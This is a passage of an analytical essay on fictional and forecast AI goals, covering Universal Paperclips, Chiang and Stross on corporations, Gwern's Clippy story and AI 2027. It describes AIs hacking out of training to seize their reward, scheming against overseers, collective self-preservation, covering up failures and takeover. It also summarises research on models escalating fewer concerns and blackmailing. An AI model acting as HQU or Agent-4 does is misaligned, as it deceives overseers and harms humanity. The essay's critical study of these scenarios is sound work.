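Exponential growth explains the long wait. That counter first visibly changes when the probes have explored one part in a hundred trillion of the universe. If the explored share doubles at a steady rate, it needs about 40 more doublings to reach 1%, then fewer than seven to reach 100%. Lantz wanted players to feel this growth. In Bailiwick Express' *A browser game about AI making paperclips*, he says our brains aren't suited to understanding exponential growth, but a clicker lets us hold it in our fingers and "feel the weight of it".

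The final count is 30 septendecillion, a 3 followed by 55 zeros. If a paperclip weighs a gram, the Earth contains enough matter for about 6 × 10²⁷ of them, so its share of the total is

6 × 10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10⁵⁵) = 2 × 10⁻²⁸,

or one paperclip in every five thousand trillion trillion. The end of humanity would be the climax of most films about AI, but here it adds practically nothing to the score.

### The Drifters

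The AI has the same problem with its probes that its supervisors had with it. To make the probes more capable, the player has to extend Trust to them, and a small percentage then stop caring about paperclips. The game calls this "value drift" and the lost probes "Drifters". If one probe in a thousand drifts, a trillion probes produce a billion Drifters. The AI can't expand without creating enemies, and in time there are enough of them to threaten it.

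The game comes closest to an inner alignment failure when some of the probes that the AI builds to make paperclips end up with a different goal. Players see this change only as a number of lost probes and don't find out what happened inside them. They also don't find out how the AI got its own goal, which is already there on the first button. The game's opening in a paperclip business also resembles the version of the story that Yudkowsky considers a misunderstanding. He still told Wired that the game was probably right about how a superintelligence would behave, because it has no drawn-out fight with the humans.

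After the player has beaten the Drifters and used up the last free matter, the Drifters' leader, the Emperor of Drift, sends a message that appears on the screen as if it were another upgrade. The Emperor says that the Drifters have lost, "but now you too must face the Drift", because the AI has run out of things to do. The Drifters offer it exile in a new world where it can still have a purpose, if it leaves the remains of this one to them.

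A player who accepts the offer starts the game again with a small bonus, while one who refuses wipes out the Drifters and has only the AI's own body left to use as material. The player dismantles the drones, factories and upgrades, and the panels that filled the screen over several hours disappear one by one. At the end only the paperclips, the original button and 92 inches of wire remain, and the player clicks until the wire runs out.

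The Vice essayist thinks that accepting the offer of a second universe means admitting that paperclips were only a game. But a real paperclip maximizer might accept in order to make more paperclips. If it counts paperclips wherever they are, a second universe could add another 30 septendecillion, while converting its own body would add only the last few. It would need to be sure that the new universe was real and that the Drifters wouldn't melt down the paperclips it left behind.

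Refusing the offer shows the difference between terminal and instrumental goals. The AI has spent the whole game acquiring and defending machinery, and now it scraps that machinery because it values the metal more as paperclips. An AI that wanted to survive for its own sake would stop while it still had a factory left.

### How a player comes to want paperclips

Lantz told Y Combinator that he wanted to give people a first-person view of the AI in the thought experiment. Players are intelligent and know there is no reason outside the game to make the number go up, yet they become entranced by it. To Lantz, the thought experiment is about this same pairing of intelligence with an absurd or worthless goal.

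A player of *Universal Paperclips* acquires a desire by playing, whereas a narrator like Face in *Crystal Society* has to explain its desires to the reader. Each upgrade makes the next one affordable, and watching the paperclip count rise faster is satisfying. A player who ends human civilization this way probably just wants to see what comes next. The game shows nobody to hate or pity, so malice and mercy have little to do with the player's choices.

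The desire also changes during play. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review of the game, points out that players have to retrain themselves early on to put making paperclips ahead of making money. They learn to care about paperclips without being told to, through a long series of small rewards, which is a little like how a machine is trained. Lantz similarly describes picking up a new game as letting something try to put a desire into his head. A player who noticed this might find it easier to believe that a machine could also end up with a goal nobody would defend.

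Frank Lantz, the game's designer, wanted players to go through a "double movement" in which they first fall into the game completely and then lean back and wonder what else in their lives is like this, such as checking a bank account or Twitter. He compares games to paintings. A painting of a horse doesn't need hay, and he thinks the gap between the picture and the animal lets us reflect on it. On this view, the game's bare numbers are an advantage, because a more realistic end of the world would leave players less room to think about why they were causing it.

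A player can only partly become a paperclip maximizer. Players pursue paperclips because it is fun, so the paperclips are an instrumental goal for them. A player who gets bored or hungry can close the browser, but a paperclip maximizer has no other desire that could make it stop. The game shows that clever people can spend hours on a goal they know is worthless, but not that a mind could want such a thing and nothing else, which is harder to believe.

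Lantz wasn't trying to warn people that disaster was coming. He told Bailiwick Express that he is an optimist, and that many people misunderstand Bostrom, whose point is that such a disaster is possible, not that it is likely. When Y Combinator's interviewer asked whether the average player learns the lessons he had described, Lantz said he might be describing something that isn't really happening.

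### What players reported

Some players did have the experience he hoped for. The Vice essayist felt "fear and grief" while taking the AI apart, and a rush of guilt after using 20 inches of the last wire in a few seconds. The friend with the stuck counter became unexpectedly emotional as it neared the end and asked the essayist to hold his hand. A HackerNoon writer annihilated the universe in 4 hours and 5 minutes, and described this as the time it took to have an existential crisis. The Rhizome reviewer got late-night texts from a friend who was playing, including "I can cure cancer soon" and "my eyes hurt".

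Writers drew different lessons from the game. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* treats it as an illustration of Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could wipe us out without being opposed to us. The Vice essay also explains that argument, but ends by comparing the game to addiction, and to markets and governments that no longer serve the people who set them up. A reviewer for Motherboard was embarrassed by how much he enjoyed the game, and admitted he couldn't work out what Lantz was trying to say with it.

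These writers all wrote for publication, and people who play for an afternoon and forget the game rarely write essays about it. But even these writers reacted most strongly to what it is like to want something too much. This is close to what Lantz wanted. It is less useful to anyone who hoped the game would teach players about AI, since players can learn a lot about their own habits without coming to think that a machine might behave the same way.

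### Is the paperclip maximizer a company?

Rhizome reads the game as a horror story about accumulation and complains that Bostrom never questions the economic system behind the race to build AI. Two science fiction authors developed the comparison with business more fully that December. One was Ted Chiang, who suggested that large corporations are the model for the single-minded machine, a view Melanie Mitchell later endorsed.

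Chiang's BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology startups already behave this way, pursuing a goal with no thought for the consequences and trying to destroy every competitor. He thinks the people who fear such an AI are probably sincere, but that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" by assuming a superintelligence would be as ruthless as they are.

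He also thinks that the strawberry picker lacks insight. It can solve problems that no human could, but it can't step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea, as almost every adult has done. Corporations lack insight too. The people who run them are presumably capable of it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang says that we expect governments to make up for this with regulation, but that the internet is almost entirely unregulated. He ends by asking companies to rethink how they practice capitalism and to behave better than the AIs they fear.

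In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs, invented sometime between 1553 and 1844. They are legal persons, they have goals, and they can replace any employee much as a body replaces its cells. He describes Tesla as a battery maximizer, because an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats. But he argues that all companies share the underlying goal of bringing in revenue, and that a company that fails at this goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one.

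Companies usually pursue revenue by selling things, but Stross says they sometimes try to change the world around them so that the money comes anyway. Car makers need roads, fuel and towns that suit drivers, so they lobby for laws that favor cars over buses and trams. He argues that the car industry is only part of a paperclip-maximizing "ecosystem" that includes oil, road building and insurance. By his account, this ecosystem kills about one and a quarter million people a year, though nobody in it has to want those deaths.

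Stross had already used a similar idea in his novel *Accelerando*. A reader of the blog Slate Star Codex recalled that the novel's hostile AIs are descended from trading systems, behave like superintelligent corporate raiders, and drive humanity out of the inner solar system by outcompeting it economically.

The comparison isn't exact. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Dude you broke the future* (2018) objected that corporations operate among other corporations and have to respond to society, while a paperclip maximizer pursues an arbitrary goal that nothing outside it can change. Customers can leave a company, and governments can fine it or break it up. Stross might reply that companies also work hard to escape this pressure. But a company that still needs customers has a reason to keep them alive that a paperclip maximizer lacks.

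### Why the resemblance doesn't settle anything

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agrees that companies and superintelligent machines would have a lot in common, since both pursue a goal regardless of what else people value. The people who make up Facebook know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Alexander rejects the conclusion that fears about AI are therefore absurd. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that we will never build any.

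He also disputes the story about Silicon Valley. He says Bostrom was at Oxford, and thinks Yudkowsky was in Chicago, when they developed the argument. He adds that philosophers and scientists took it up before technology billionaires did. If so, the argument can't have started as a picture of how those billionaires run their companies, but the billionaires might still find it convincing for the reason Chiang gives.

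Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI to discuss it. One suggested that everybody should be friends and worry about both. Their reading of Chiang fits most of the essay, but Alexander was answering a claim that Chiang does make. Chiang writes that the fears of AI, though genuine, don't have to "reflect a real threat", and he attributes them to what technologists are like.

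Chiang's remarks about insight also weaken his argument, because his comparison with companies makes the danger from machines easier to believe. He says a superintelligent AI ought to realize that strawberry fields everywhere aren't in anyone's best interests. But his example of something without that insight is a company, which is full of people capable of it. If a company can contain all that understanding and still chase market share, a machine might understand perfectly well what we think of strawberry fields and go on planting them.

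*Universal Paperclips* initially fits both interpretations. In the first stage the AI is a company that advertises, trades shares and buys out competitors. At the start of the second stage it gives up money altogether, and from then on the plot makes more sense as a story about a machine. Stross's companies make products to earn revenue, whereas the AI earned revenue only to make paperclips. Losing every customer would ruin a company, but the AI no longer needs customers.

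Playing the game still favors Chiang and Stross's reading. Rhizome notes that even after players learn to put paperclips before wealth, they are still generating numbers and turning the universe into a private factory. Most people have encountered that kind of greed but not a superintelligence. The game also can't be evidence about what real machines will do, because Lantz wrote its rules to follow the thought experiment.

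Chiang hasn't changed his mind. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as saying that most of our fears about technology are best understood as fears about "how capitalism will use" it. This view is compatible with worrying about machines, since companies build the machines and instruct them. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports an experiment with eight language models and 3,600 trials, in which an instruction to maximize profit made the models' judgments of ambiguous safety signals more permissive by 6.8 percentage points. It also made them 13.9 points less likely to pass a concern up to the governing board. An equally forceful instruction to put safety first produced no comparable shift. The models were following an ordinary business instruction and had no terminal goal of making money, so they are very different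 from paperclip maximizers, but the result could reasonably trouble both people who worry about companies and people who worry about machines.

### Could a paperclip world be worth having?

Chiang and Stross accept that a world devoted to paperclips would be dreadful but disagree about who is likely to create it. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, questions how dreadful it would be. He says that a machine indifferent to human life would be a catastrophe for humanity, but he suspects that the world it built could be surprisingly rich.

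Arun argues that to make that many paperclips, the machines would need new ways of extracting metal, travel between planets and vast amounts of energy. They would also need science, and perhaps play and art to keep their thinking creative. If they ran different software, they would compete and evolve, and some would learn to cooperate. Something that works like friendship or hatred might follow. Arun compares this to our own history, in which evolution selected only for reproduction but produced music and philosophy as side effects.

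The outcome depends on whether anyone enforces the goal. Without a central authority, machines that spend slightly more effort on copying themselves and slightly less on paperclips would gradually take over. If loyal machines increase by 10% in each generation and disloyal ones by 11%, and only one machine in a million is disloyal at the start, the disloyal ones will be in the majority after about 1,530 generations. They might keep making some paperclips for a while out of habit. With a central authority, the machines would be more like the cells of one body, but some would still go rogue, as cancer cells do, and a few might become elusive enough to survive.

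These rogue machines closely resemble the Drifters. In the game, the player is the central authority and can eventually defeat them, while Arun thinks hunting down the last of them might not be worth the effort. The Vice essayist also imagines rebel probes working out of sight during the final stage, trying to warn and defend the civilizations in the AI's path. A player can't tell whether the universe behind the numbers is a lifeless factory or full of Arun's artists and friends.

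Arun's argument partly revives the view that whatever a superior mind creates will be worthwhile, which Yudkowsky says he invented the paperclip example to answer. Arun argues that the value would come from what the machines did and felt while making paperclips, though he leaves open whether they would feel anything. He doesn't claim that the paperclips themselves have value. His comparison with evolution is weaker where there is a central authority. Unlike evolution, a maximizer could foresee its machines taking up music and could forbid it. It would allow art only as long as art led to more paperclips, and it would keep looking for a more efficient substitute.

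Even then, the machines' civilization would be temporary if the maximizer behaved like a player who refuses the Drifters' offer, because it would eventually melt down the artists along with the factories. In a universe as large as ours, that might not happen for billions of years, far longer than human art has lasted.

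## Gwern's Clippy: a goal picked up from stories

In Gwern's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI called HQU starts out with no interest in paperclips or conquest. Within a day it has read about an evil AI called Clippy, wondered whether it might be Clippy, and begun to act the part. Within a month it has destroyed humanity, although nobody in the story asks for paperclips or gets any.

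HQU comes from an experiment that a researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, runs again because a reviewer wants error bars in his latest paper. The experiment evolves better and better learning programs, and this run is small enough that he doesn't need an ethics board's approval. He starts it and goes out. The programs play simulated games, predict the next word of web pages and write code. For each task they get a *reward*, a number that measures how well they did, and the experiment keeps the programs that earn more.

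### From a suspicion to a motive

At three in the morning, with nobody watching, HQU acquires the concept of being an agent in a world. It realizes that somebody is training it on an endless series of tasks, and that its reward comes from a piece of software running on computers like its own. Gwern then builds its motive in five steps:

1. HQU reads a scrap of an old website about AIs that behave well at first and later turn to some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. The text is a dialogue with an evil AI called Clippy. MoogleBook had removed politically sensitive terms from the training data, but "paperclip" was apparently not on the list.
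2. To predict Clippy's next words, HQU has to play Clippy. It notices that its own history, a long series of random tasks with a few makeshift safety measures, is just what the history of an evil AI would look like. The idea that it might be Clippy improves its predictions, so it keeps the idea and gives it a probability of about 0.001%.
3. Later HQU reads a review of a game about paperclips on the scale of the universe, presumably *Universal Paperclips*. It imagines Clippy's story through to the end, where Clippy controls the computers that set its reward, raises the reward, and rules the world so that nobody can interfere. HQU estimates the reward for this and gets a figure far beyond anything it has ever received.
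4. Even a tiny chance of being Clippy now makes Clippy's plan attractive. HQU's choices shift slightly towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack.
5. HQU notices the shift. Clippy would be more likely than other AIs to behave like this, so HQU treats its own behavior as evidence. The probability reaches 0.1% and keeps rising.

HQU then asks itself what Clippy would do next, and breaks out of its training environment. A safe AI would not have done this, so HQU is now almost certain that it is Clippy. Gwern calls it Clippy from then on, a change one reader found "delightfully chilling".

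### A tiny chance of an enormous reward

Gwern doesn't put a figure on the reward. Suppose that HQU expects 1,000 points from carrying on as usual, and a trillion from Clippy's plan if it really is Clippy. At a probability of 0.001%, the plan is worth

0.00001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 points,

or ten thousand times as much as carrying on. At these odds the plan is worth trying if it pays more than 100,000 times the usual reward. Once the probability has risen to 0.1%, a thousand times is enough.

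The weak point is that HQU's chance of seizing the computers depends on its own skill and their security, not on whether it resembles a character on an old website. In the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a reader called Algon suggested a more sensible reading. HQU sees that Clippy's situation was like its own, uses its reward predictor to check whether the same plan would earn reward, and finds that it would. On this reading, the website gives HQU the idea, and HQU needs to believe only that the plan might work.

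The gamble also resembles *Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle in which a stranger promises you so much for your wallet that handing it over seems worthwhile, however little you believe him. Another reader proposed using the same trick on HQU, with a story about a friendly AI that gets an even larger reward. Algon doubted that this would work, because an AI that cares less about later rewards can expect only a limited total.

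That limit could also stop Clippy. Suppose HQU can earn at most 1 point per step, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before. An eternity of perfect scores is then worth only 100 points, and a 0.001% chance of it is worth a thousandth of a point. HQU would earn more by doing its tasks. But Clippy's plan includes rewriting the reward, so the limit would protect MoogleBook only if HQU never expected to remove it.

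Letting HQU set its reward to infinity would cause a different problem, because a plan with one chance in a million would have the same infinite expected value as a plan that was almost certain to work. One reader wondered whether such an AI would do nothing, since it would have no reason to prefer one plan to another. Another suggested that HQU might store its reward in a format that can't represent infinity, which would keep the reward enormous but finite, as the plot requires.

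Clippy makes the same kind of gamble twice more. It hurries its takeover because it can't be completely sure nobody has noticed it, which Gwern calls the biggest mistake it would ever make. At the end, with the Earth secure, it launches the remaining nuclear missiles because it can't be completely sure nobody else is among the stars.

### Can HQU learn who it is by watching itself?

To go from 0.001% to 0.1%, HQU needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely if HQU is Clippy as if it isn't. Suppose Clippy would certainly start learning to hack, and a harmless AI would do so 1% of the time. HQU sees itself learning to hack, multiplies the odds by 100, and gets 0.1%.

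But HQU also knows that it started learning to hack because it had read about Clippy and calculated that the gamble was worthwhile. Any other AI that wanted reward could have read the same text and done the same calculation, so HQU is counting an effect of its suspicion as new evidence for it. If a harmless AI in HQU's position would start learning to hack 99% of the time, that behavior is only 1.01 times as likely if HQU is Clippy as if it is harmless, and the probability that HQU is Clippy stays at about 0.001%.

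The loop is therefore bad reasoning, and Gwern calls the original idea "delusional". But the loop still explains how HQU changes. Being Clippy just means behaving as Clippy would, so there is no hidden fact about whether HQU was Clippy all along. Similarly, someone who reads an article about insomnia might lie awake worrying and take this as proof of having insomnia. The proof is poor, but the worrying has still made them sleep badly.

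In Gwern's story, the probability also rises quickly, by "1 log odds" an hour. If this means the odds grow tenfold every hour, HQU would go from 0.1% to about 50% in three hours, before the researcher is back at work.

### The reward is the reward

Clippy is a role that HQU plays and a joke about the Microsoft Office paperclip, which used to offer help with writing letters. HQU imagines Clippy looking over its recent behavior and offering to help it take over the world. HQU's terminal goal is reward, which it wanted before it had read anything about paperclips. The LessWrong account called Clippy refused to tamper with its own sensors because it wanted real paperclips, whereas HQU's whole plan is to tamper with its reward number because it wants the number itself.

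HQU knows that its makers would call this cheating and doesn't care, because "The reward is the reward." Gwern compares HQU to a small child or a dog that will pretend to care about anything you want as long as it gets treats.

HQU's makers used reward as a stand-in for doing the tasks well, and HQU pursues the stand-in, so the story is closer to an outer alignment failure than to the squiggle maximizer, whose goal is unexplained. One reader questioned whether HQU would want reward at all, arguing that reward strengthens whatever the AI has just done, which doesn't by itself teach it to plan for as much future reward as possible. A dog given many biscuits for sitting might simply have learned to sit. Gwern has a partial answer, because HQU contains a component that predicts reward and uses those predictions to compare plans, but a reader who doubts that training would produce such a planner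 has no reason to believe the rest of the plot.

Near the end, the narrator assures readers that the machine doesn't really think, plan or want anything beyond a mechanical score, and then adds, "The deaths, however, are real." A commenter asked whether Gwern meant this. He answered that he was mocking people who say such things, and that consciousness is irrelevant to safety unless a machine without it would permanently lack some crucial ability.

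### Giving the absurd goal a cause

The Clippy account and *Universal Paperclips* don't explain where the goal came from, and Yudkowsky's own version is hard to dramatize. Gwern wrote a scene readers can picture, in which a machine reads something and recognizes itself in it.

Readers can follow each step, and no step requires a stupid character. The researcher is careless, but he never tells the AI to maximize paperclips, which people say nobody would do. The AI closely resembles the standard paperclip maximizer because it has read about it, as many of Gwern's readers have. Without that explanation, the resemblance would be a strange coincidence.

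But reading about Clippy explains HQU's role better than its goal. HQU was already prepared to do anything for reward, which readers may miss if they remember only that an AI read about Clippy and became Clippy. If HQU had read about Skynet instead, it could have imagined the same takeover and the same reward, and Gwern would only have had to change the name and the jokes. HQU even considers other characters it might be, including one named after CelestAI, the pony-loving AI of *Friendship Is Optimal*.

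Many people have read a list of symptoms or a horoscope and thought it described them, so readers can imagine HQU's moment of recognition by remembering their own. Yudkowsky had warned against understanding alien minds in this way. Gwern relies on it for the moment of recognition but not afterward, because few readers will share HQU's indifference to everything except a number.

### Technobabble that turns out to be real

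Gwern introduces the story as a way to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning", that is, to make familiar techniques look strange. He filled it with links to research papers but considered hiding them. He hoped people would first read the story as made-up technobabble, then discover on a second reading that it drew on many real papers. He built a "reader mode" for his website that hides the links until the reader reaches the end of the page.

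A reader on the Alignment Forum who already knew many of the papers still couldn't work out how HQU fits together. The reader asked, for example, whether HQU keeps its model of the world from one stage of the experiment to the next or starts again. HQU also undergoes *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly learns the rule behind them. The reader couldn't see why the plot needed this instead of any other sudden improvement, and said that several references didn't seem to be "doing work". This criticism matters more than it would for most science fiction because Gwern had told readers that his story was grounded in the research literature.

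The question about memory matters for the "am I Clippy?" loop because a suspicion of 0.001% can grow only if HQU still has it the next time it thinks about itself. Gwern writes that the software copies what HQU has learned into each new episode, but the reader wanted to know how this fits with an evolutionary search that keeps trying new programs.

Another reader called the links a "Gish gallop", the debating tactic of making more weak arguments than an opponent can answer. Somebody replied that a Gish gallop jumps between unrelated arguments, while Gwern's links support the steps of a single one. This seems fair, although a link can show that a technique exists without showing that it would do what the plot requires. The references are most useful against readers who think all of HQU's abilities are fantasy, but they can't show that an AI would mistake itself for a character.

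### Writing for machines to read

One reader suggested flooding the internet with plausible stories about friendly AIs, which might lead an AI to become something better than Clippy. Another replied that HQU becomes Clippy because it would expect so much reward if it were Clippy, and that it would expect nothing comparable from being one of the friendly AIs. A third thought that HQU should at least try being good first, since it could still take over the world if it later discovered that it was Clippy.

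Iceman, who created CelestAI, posted a comment that seems to address a future AI. He insisted that CelestAI is much more likely to exist than Clippy, and recommended transcripts of the *My Little Pony* cartoon to any reader that can't process videos yet. Somebody congratulated him on saving humankind. Another reader thought it very implausible that HQU would become Clippy in this way, but still asked whether Gwern could keep web crawlers away from the story.

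Researchers have since found that text about AI can affect how a model behaves. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes responded as if it were in a fictional setting from one of the company's own papers, because its training data included about 150,000 transcripts from that research. The company thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behavior more broadly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small models from scratch and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Models trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. This fell to 31% when the researchers removed most text about AI, rose to 51% when they added documents about AIs behaving badly, and fell to 9% when they added documents about AIs behaving well. The bad documents made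 no difference on questions about other scenarios, and stories about good AIs helped much less than article-like documents did. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues got better results from fiction. They think Claude had treated a test of whether it would blackmail someone as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, an expectation it most likely learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The closest parallel to HQU watching itself is an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, described in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Models that had learned to cheat for reward began to misbehave in other ways, but not if they had also read documents that broke the link between cheating and being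 bad.

In these experiments, models seem to pick up expectations about how an AI behaves and then act on them. None of the experiments shows the more complex process of a model calculating that it might be a famous villain and would gain a large reward by acting like one. The friendly stories are therefore more promising than they looked in the comments, because they may work without offering the AI any reward. Tice and colleagues used some stories from a group called Hyperstition, which had collected hundreds of thousands about well-behaved AIs.

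## AI 2027 and other 2025 scenarios: mixed goals in place of paperclips

By 2025, anyone writing about an AI takeover could talk to AI systems that had been trained on much of the internet, followed instructions in plain English and had no apparent goal of making paperclips. That year's takeover scenarios include Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous AI has a mix of goals acquired through its work.

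*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its AIs, Agent-1 to Agent-5. Its first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who had answered Ted Chiang's essay on corporations, rewrote the team's material, and the introduction credits him with "the fun parts of the story". The team says it aimed for predictive accuracy, so it needed a goal that a language model might plausibly end up with, rather than one chosen just to make a point.

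### What Agent-4 wants

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed, mostly to do AI research. *AI 2027* calls what the copies want as a group a "complicated mess" and summarizes it as "Keep doing AI R&D, keep growing in knowledge and understanding and influence", along with staying in operation. Some of these drives are useful in software development, such as writing code that works, spotting problems quickly and not wasting computing power. Others are side effects of the training, such as curiosity and a drive to gain power. The copies have almost no concern for people, which *AI 2027* compares to how little most people care what insects want.

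Very little about Agent-4 is alien. *AI 2027* compares it to a chief executive who follows regulations only because he must and dreams of the day somebody cuts the red tape. But Agent-4 lacks HAL's fear of death. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, because that happens all the time in its work. Only the collective protects itself, much as human organizations do, because surviving helps it get everything else it wants.

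Agent-4's drives look like diligence, whereas a paperclip maximizer's goal looks absurd as soon as it is revealed. For months Agent-4 mostly does what OpenBrain asks. It has no reason to run away, because staying will let it design its own successor.

### How training produced it

*AI 2027* moves most of the training, the part of Yudkowsky's version that is hard to dramatize, out of the plot and into a box that readers can open or skip. The box goes roughly like this:

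1. OpenBrain trains a network to predict text. The network learns to imitate any author and understands human concepts fairly well, but it has no settled character.
2. OpenBrain trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot and to follow a written document called the Spec. This works, and the network settles into that one character.
3. Long training on difficult tasks wears the character down. "Honest" comes to allow a convenient turn of phrase, and the AI starts to think that it may lie if a task requires it.
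4. Some means turn into ends. At first the AI gathers information and resources in order to be a better assistant. Working out that reason each time uses up computing power, so training gradually removes the reason and leaves the habit.
5. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through far more of the same training, until the original character is unrecognizable.

In the fourth step, which is the least familiar, an instrumental goal becomes a terminal one without anyone ordering it or the AI deciding on it. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps of computation, and the AI spends 50 of them checking whether more data would help the user. In training the answer is nearly always yes. A version that skips the check needs only 950 steps and scores slightly better, so training favors it. When the AI later meets a task where more data would help nobody, it gathers the data anyway.

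The result is mainly an inner alignment failure, but it is also partly an outer one, because OpenBrain's scoring doesn't match the Spec. The Spec requires honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the scoring can only reward claims for looking honest. An AI that learned exactly what the scoring rewarded would therefore depart from the Spec, and Agent-4's drives match neither the scoring nor the Spec.

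In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but nothing conclusive, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. This vote has the same role in the plot as the foolish order in the familiar paperclip story, but it works better because no one has to be a fool, and a reader can disagree with the six and still understand them.

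### An audience that approves of everything

The vote leads to the "race" ending. *AI 2027* also has a "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026).

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 and faces the same problem its makers had. It wants a successor that shares its values, but it doesn't know which of its conflicting preferences are real goals and which are only urges or habits. It puts off the question by building Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can keep growing in whatever ways it wants. The scenario therefore does include a machine with a single goal, but only because Agent-4, whose own goals are mixed, found it convenient to build one.

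Agent-5 makes a deal with the leading Chinese AI, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030 because people have become an obstacle to its expansion. By 2035 the Earth is "Agent-4's version of utopia", covered in datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders. The AI has also engineered human-like creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit all day in something like an office, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of it.

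*AI 2027* says only that the creatures satisfy some of Agent-4's drives, not which ones. A likely candidate appears much earlier in the story, when Agent-1 learns a drive for "self-presentation", the tendency to show its results in the best possible light. Agent-3 is also strongly inclined to do whatever looks good to its overseers. During training, good results and the overseers' approval usually came together. The creatures supply the approval without the judgment that made it valuable. Yudkowsky's AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces makes the same substitution, but a reader can picture these offices more easily than a molecular smile.

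An attentive reader can infer more about an AI's training from this ending than from one about paperclips or stamps, though an inattentive reader will remember it as a grotesque joke. If Agent-4 had been trained without overseers to please, the takeover could still have gone ahead, but the corgi people would presumably not exist.

With mixed goals in place of paperclips, however, a reader who believes that whatever a superior mind creates must be worthwhile could finish *AI 2027* still believing it. Nobody could mistake a universe of paperclips for an achievement, but Agent-4's successors do "enormously successful and impressive research", and in the story's last lines Earth-born civilization has a glorious future, though without humans.

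### Six guesses about goals

The team had to pick one set of goals for its story, but it also published the alternatives. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sorts the possibilities into six groups and adds two ways of combining them. He and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated how likely each was to feature prominently in an AI like Agent-3. Their estimates add up to far more than 100% because several possibilities can be true at once.

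| What the AI ends up pursuing | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals written in the Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the Spec differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or whatever would have earned it in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, including power and knowledge | 50% | 80% | 50% |
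| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| One goal in some situations and another elsewhere | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against one another | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The fourth row describes the motive of Gwern's HQU. Kokotajlo's main argument for it is that an AI with any other goal will sometimes score lower than one obsessed with its score, so training will push it towards that obsession. He also gives several arguments against it. Training stops after a finite number of steps, so rare conflicts between the score and other goals may never matter. People also learn from rewards, yet few live for reward alone, and heroin addicts are perhaps the nearest case. Although the three authors had worked on the same story, one of them thought reward was ten times as likely to matter as another did.

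Agent-4's drives belong in the fifth row, which an experiment with a simulated maze illustrates. Researchers trained a small network to find a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it on its way to the corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese had worked equally well in training, so the researchers couldn't have told from the scores which of them the network had learned.

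"Something else" covers an AI that reasons its way to its own philosophy or takes its goals from science fiction, much as HQU took its role from a website. Kokotajlo adds that such stories would matter only if the heavy training on tasks didn't later erase their influence.

The last two rows take the device furthest from paperclips. Suppose that an AI cares about success and honesty, and counts success three times as much. It has failed at a task and can cover this up, which rates 8 for success and 0 for honesty, or admit it, which rates 4 and 10. Covering up is worth

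(3 × 8) + (1 × 0) = 24,

and admitting the failure is worth

(3 × 4) + (1 × 10) = 22.

This AI covers up the failure, but it would confess if doing so meant giving up slightly less success. An AI whose goal depends on the situation doesn't weigh one goal against another. It might pursue success whenever the rules are vague, and confess whenever the Spec plainly tells it to, however much success it loses. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that pursues profit until there is a visible disaster nearby, and then drops everything to help. Such a company doesn't send a tenth of its profits to disaster relief elsewhere, as it would if it were balancing profit against helping people.

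He thinks the usual model of an agent as a maximizer makes people overlook this possibility, along with principles such as keeping promises, which concern how an agent acts more than what it brings about, and goals that hold steady only in familiar circumstances. Goals of this last kind are useful to a writer because the AI can behave well for two hundred pages without pretending, then behave badly when its situation changes.

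Any story this detailed is probably wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that an AI's exact goal is very hard to predict, so "anything you say individually will be unlikely". Readers therefore have no more reason to expect corgi people than paperclips. *AI 2027* is meant to support a more general, less memorable claim, that training could leave an AI with some mixture of goals nobody chose.

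### Language models that seem almost human

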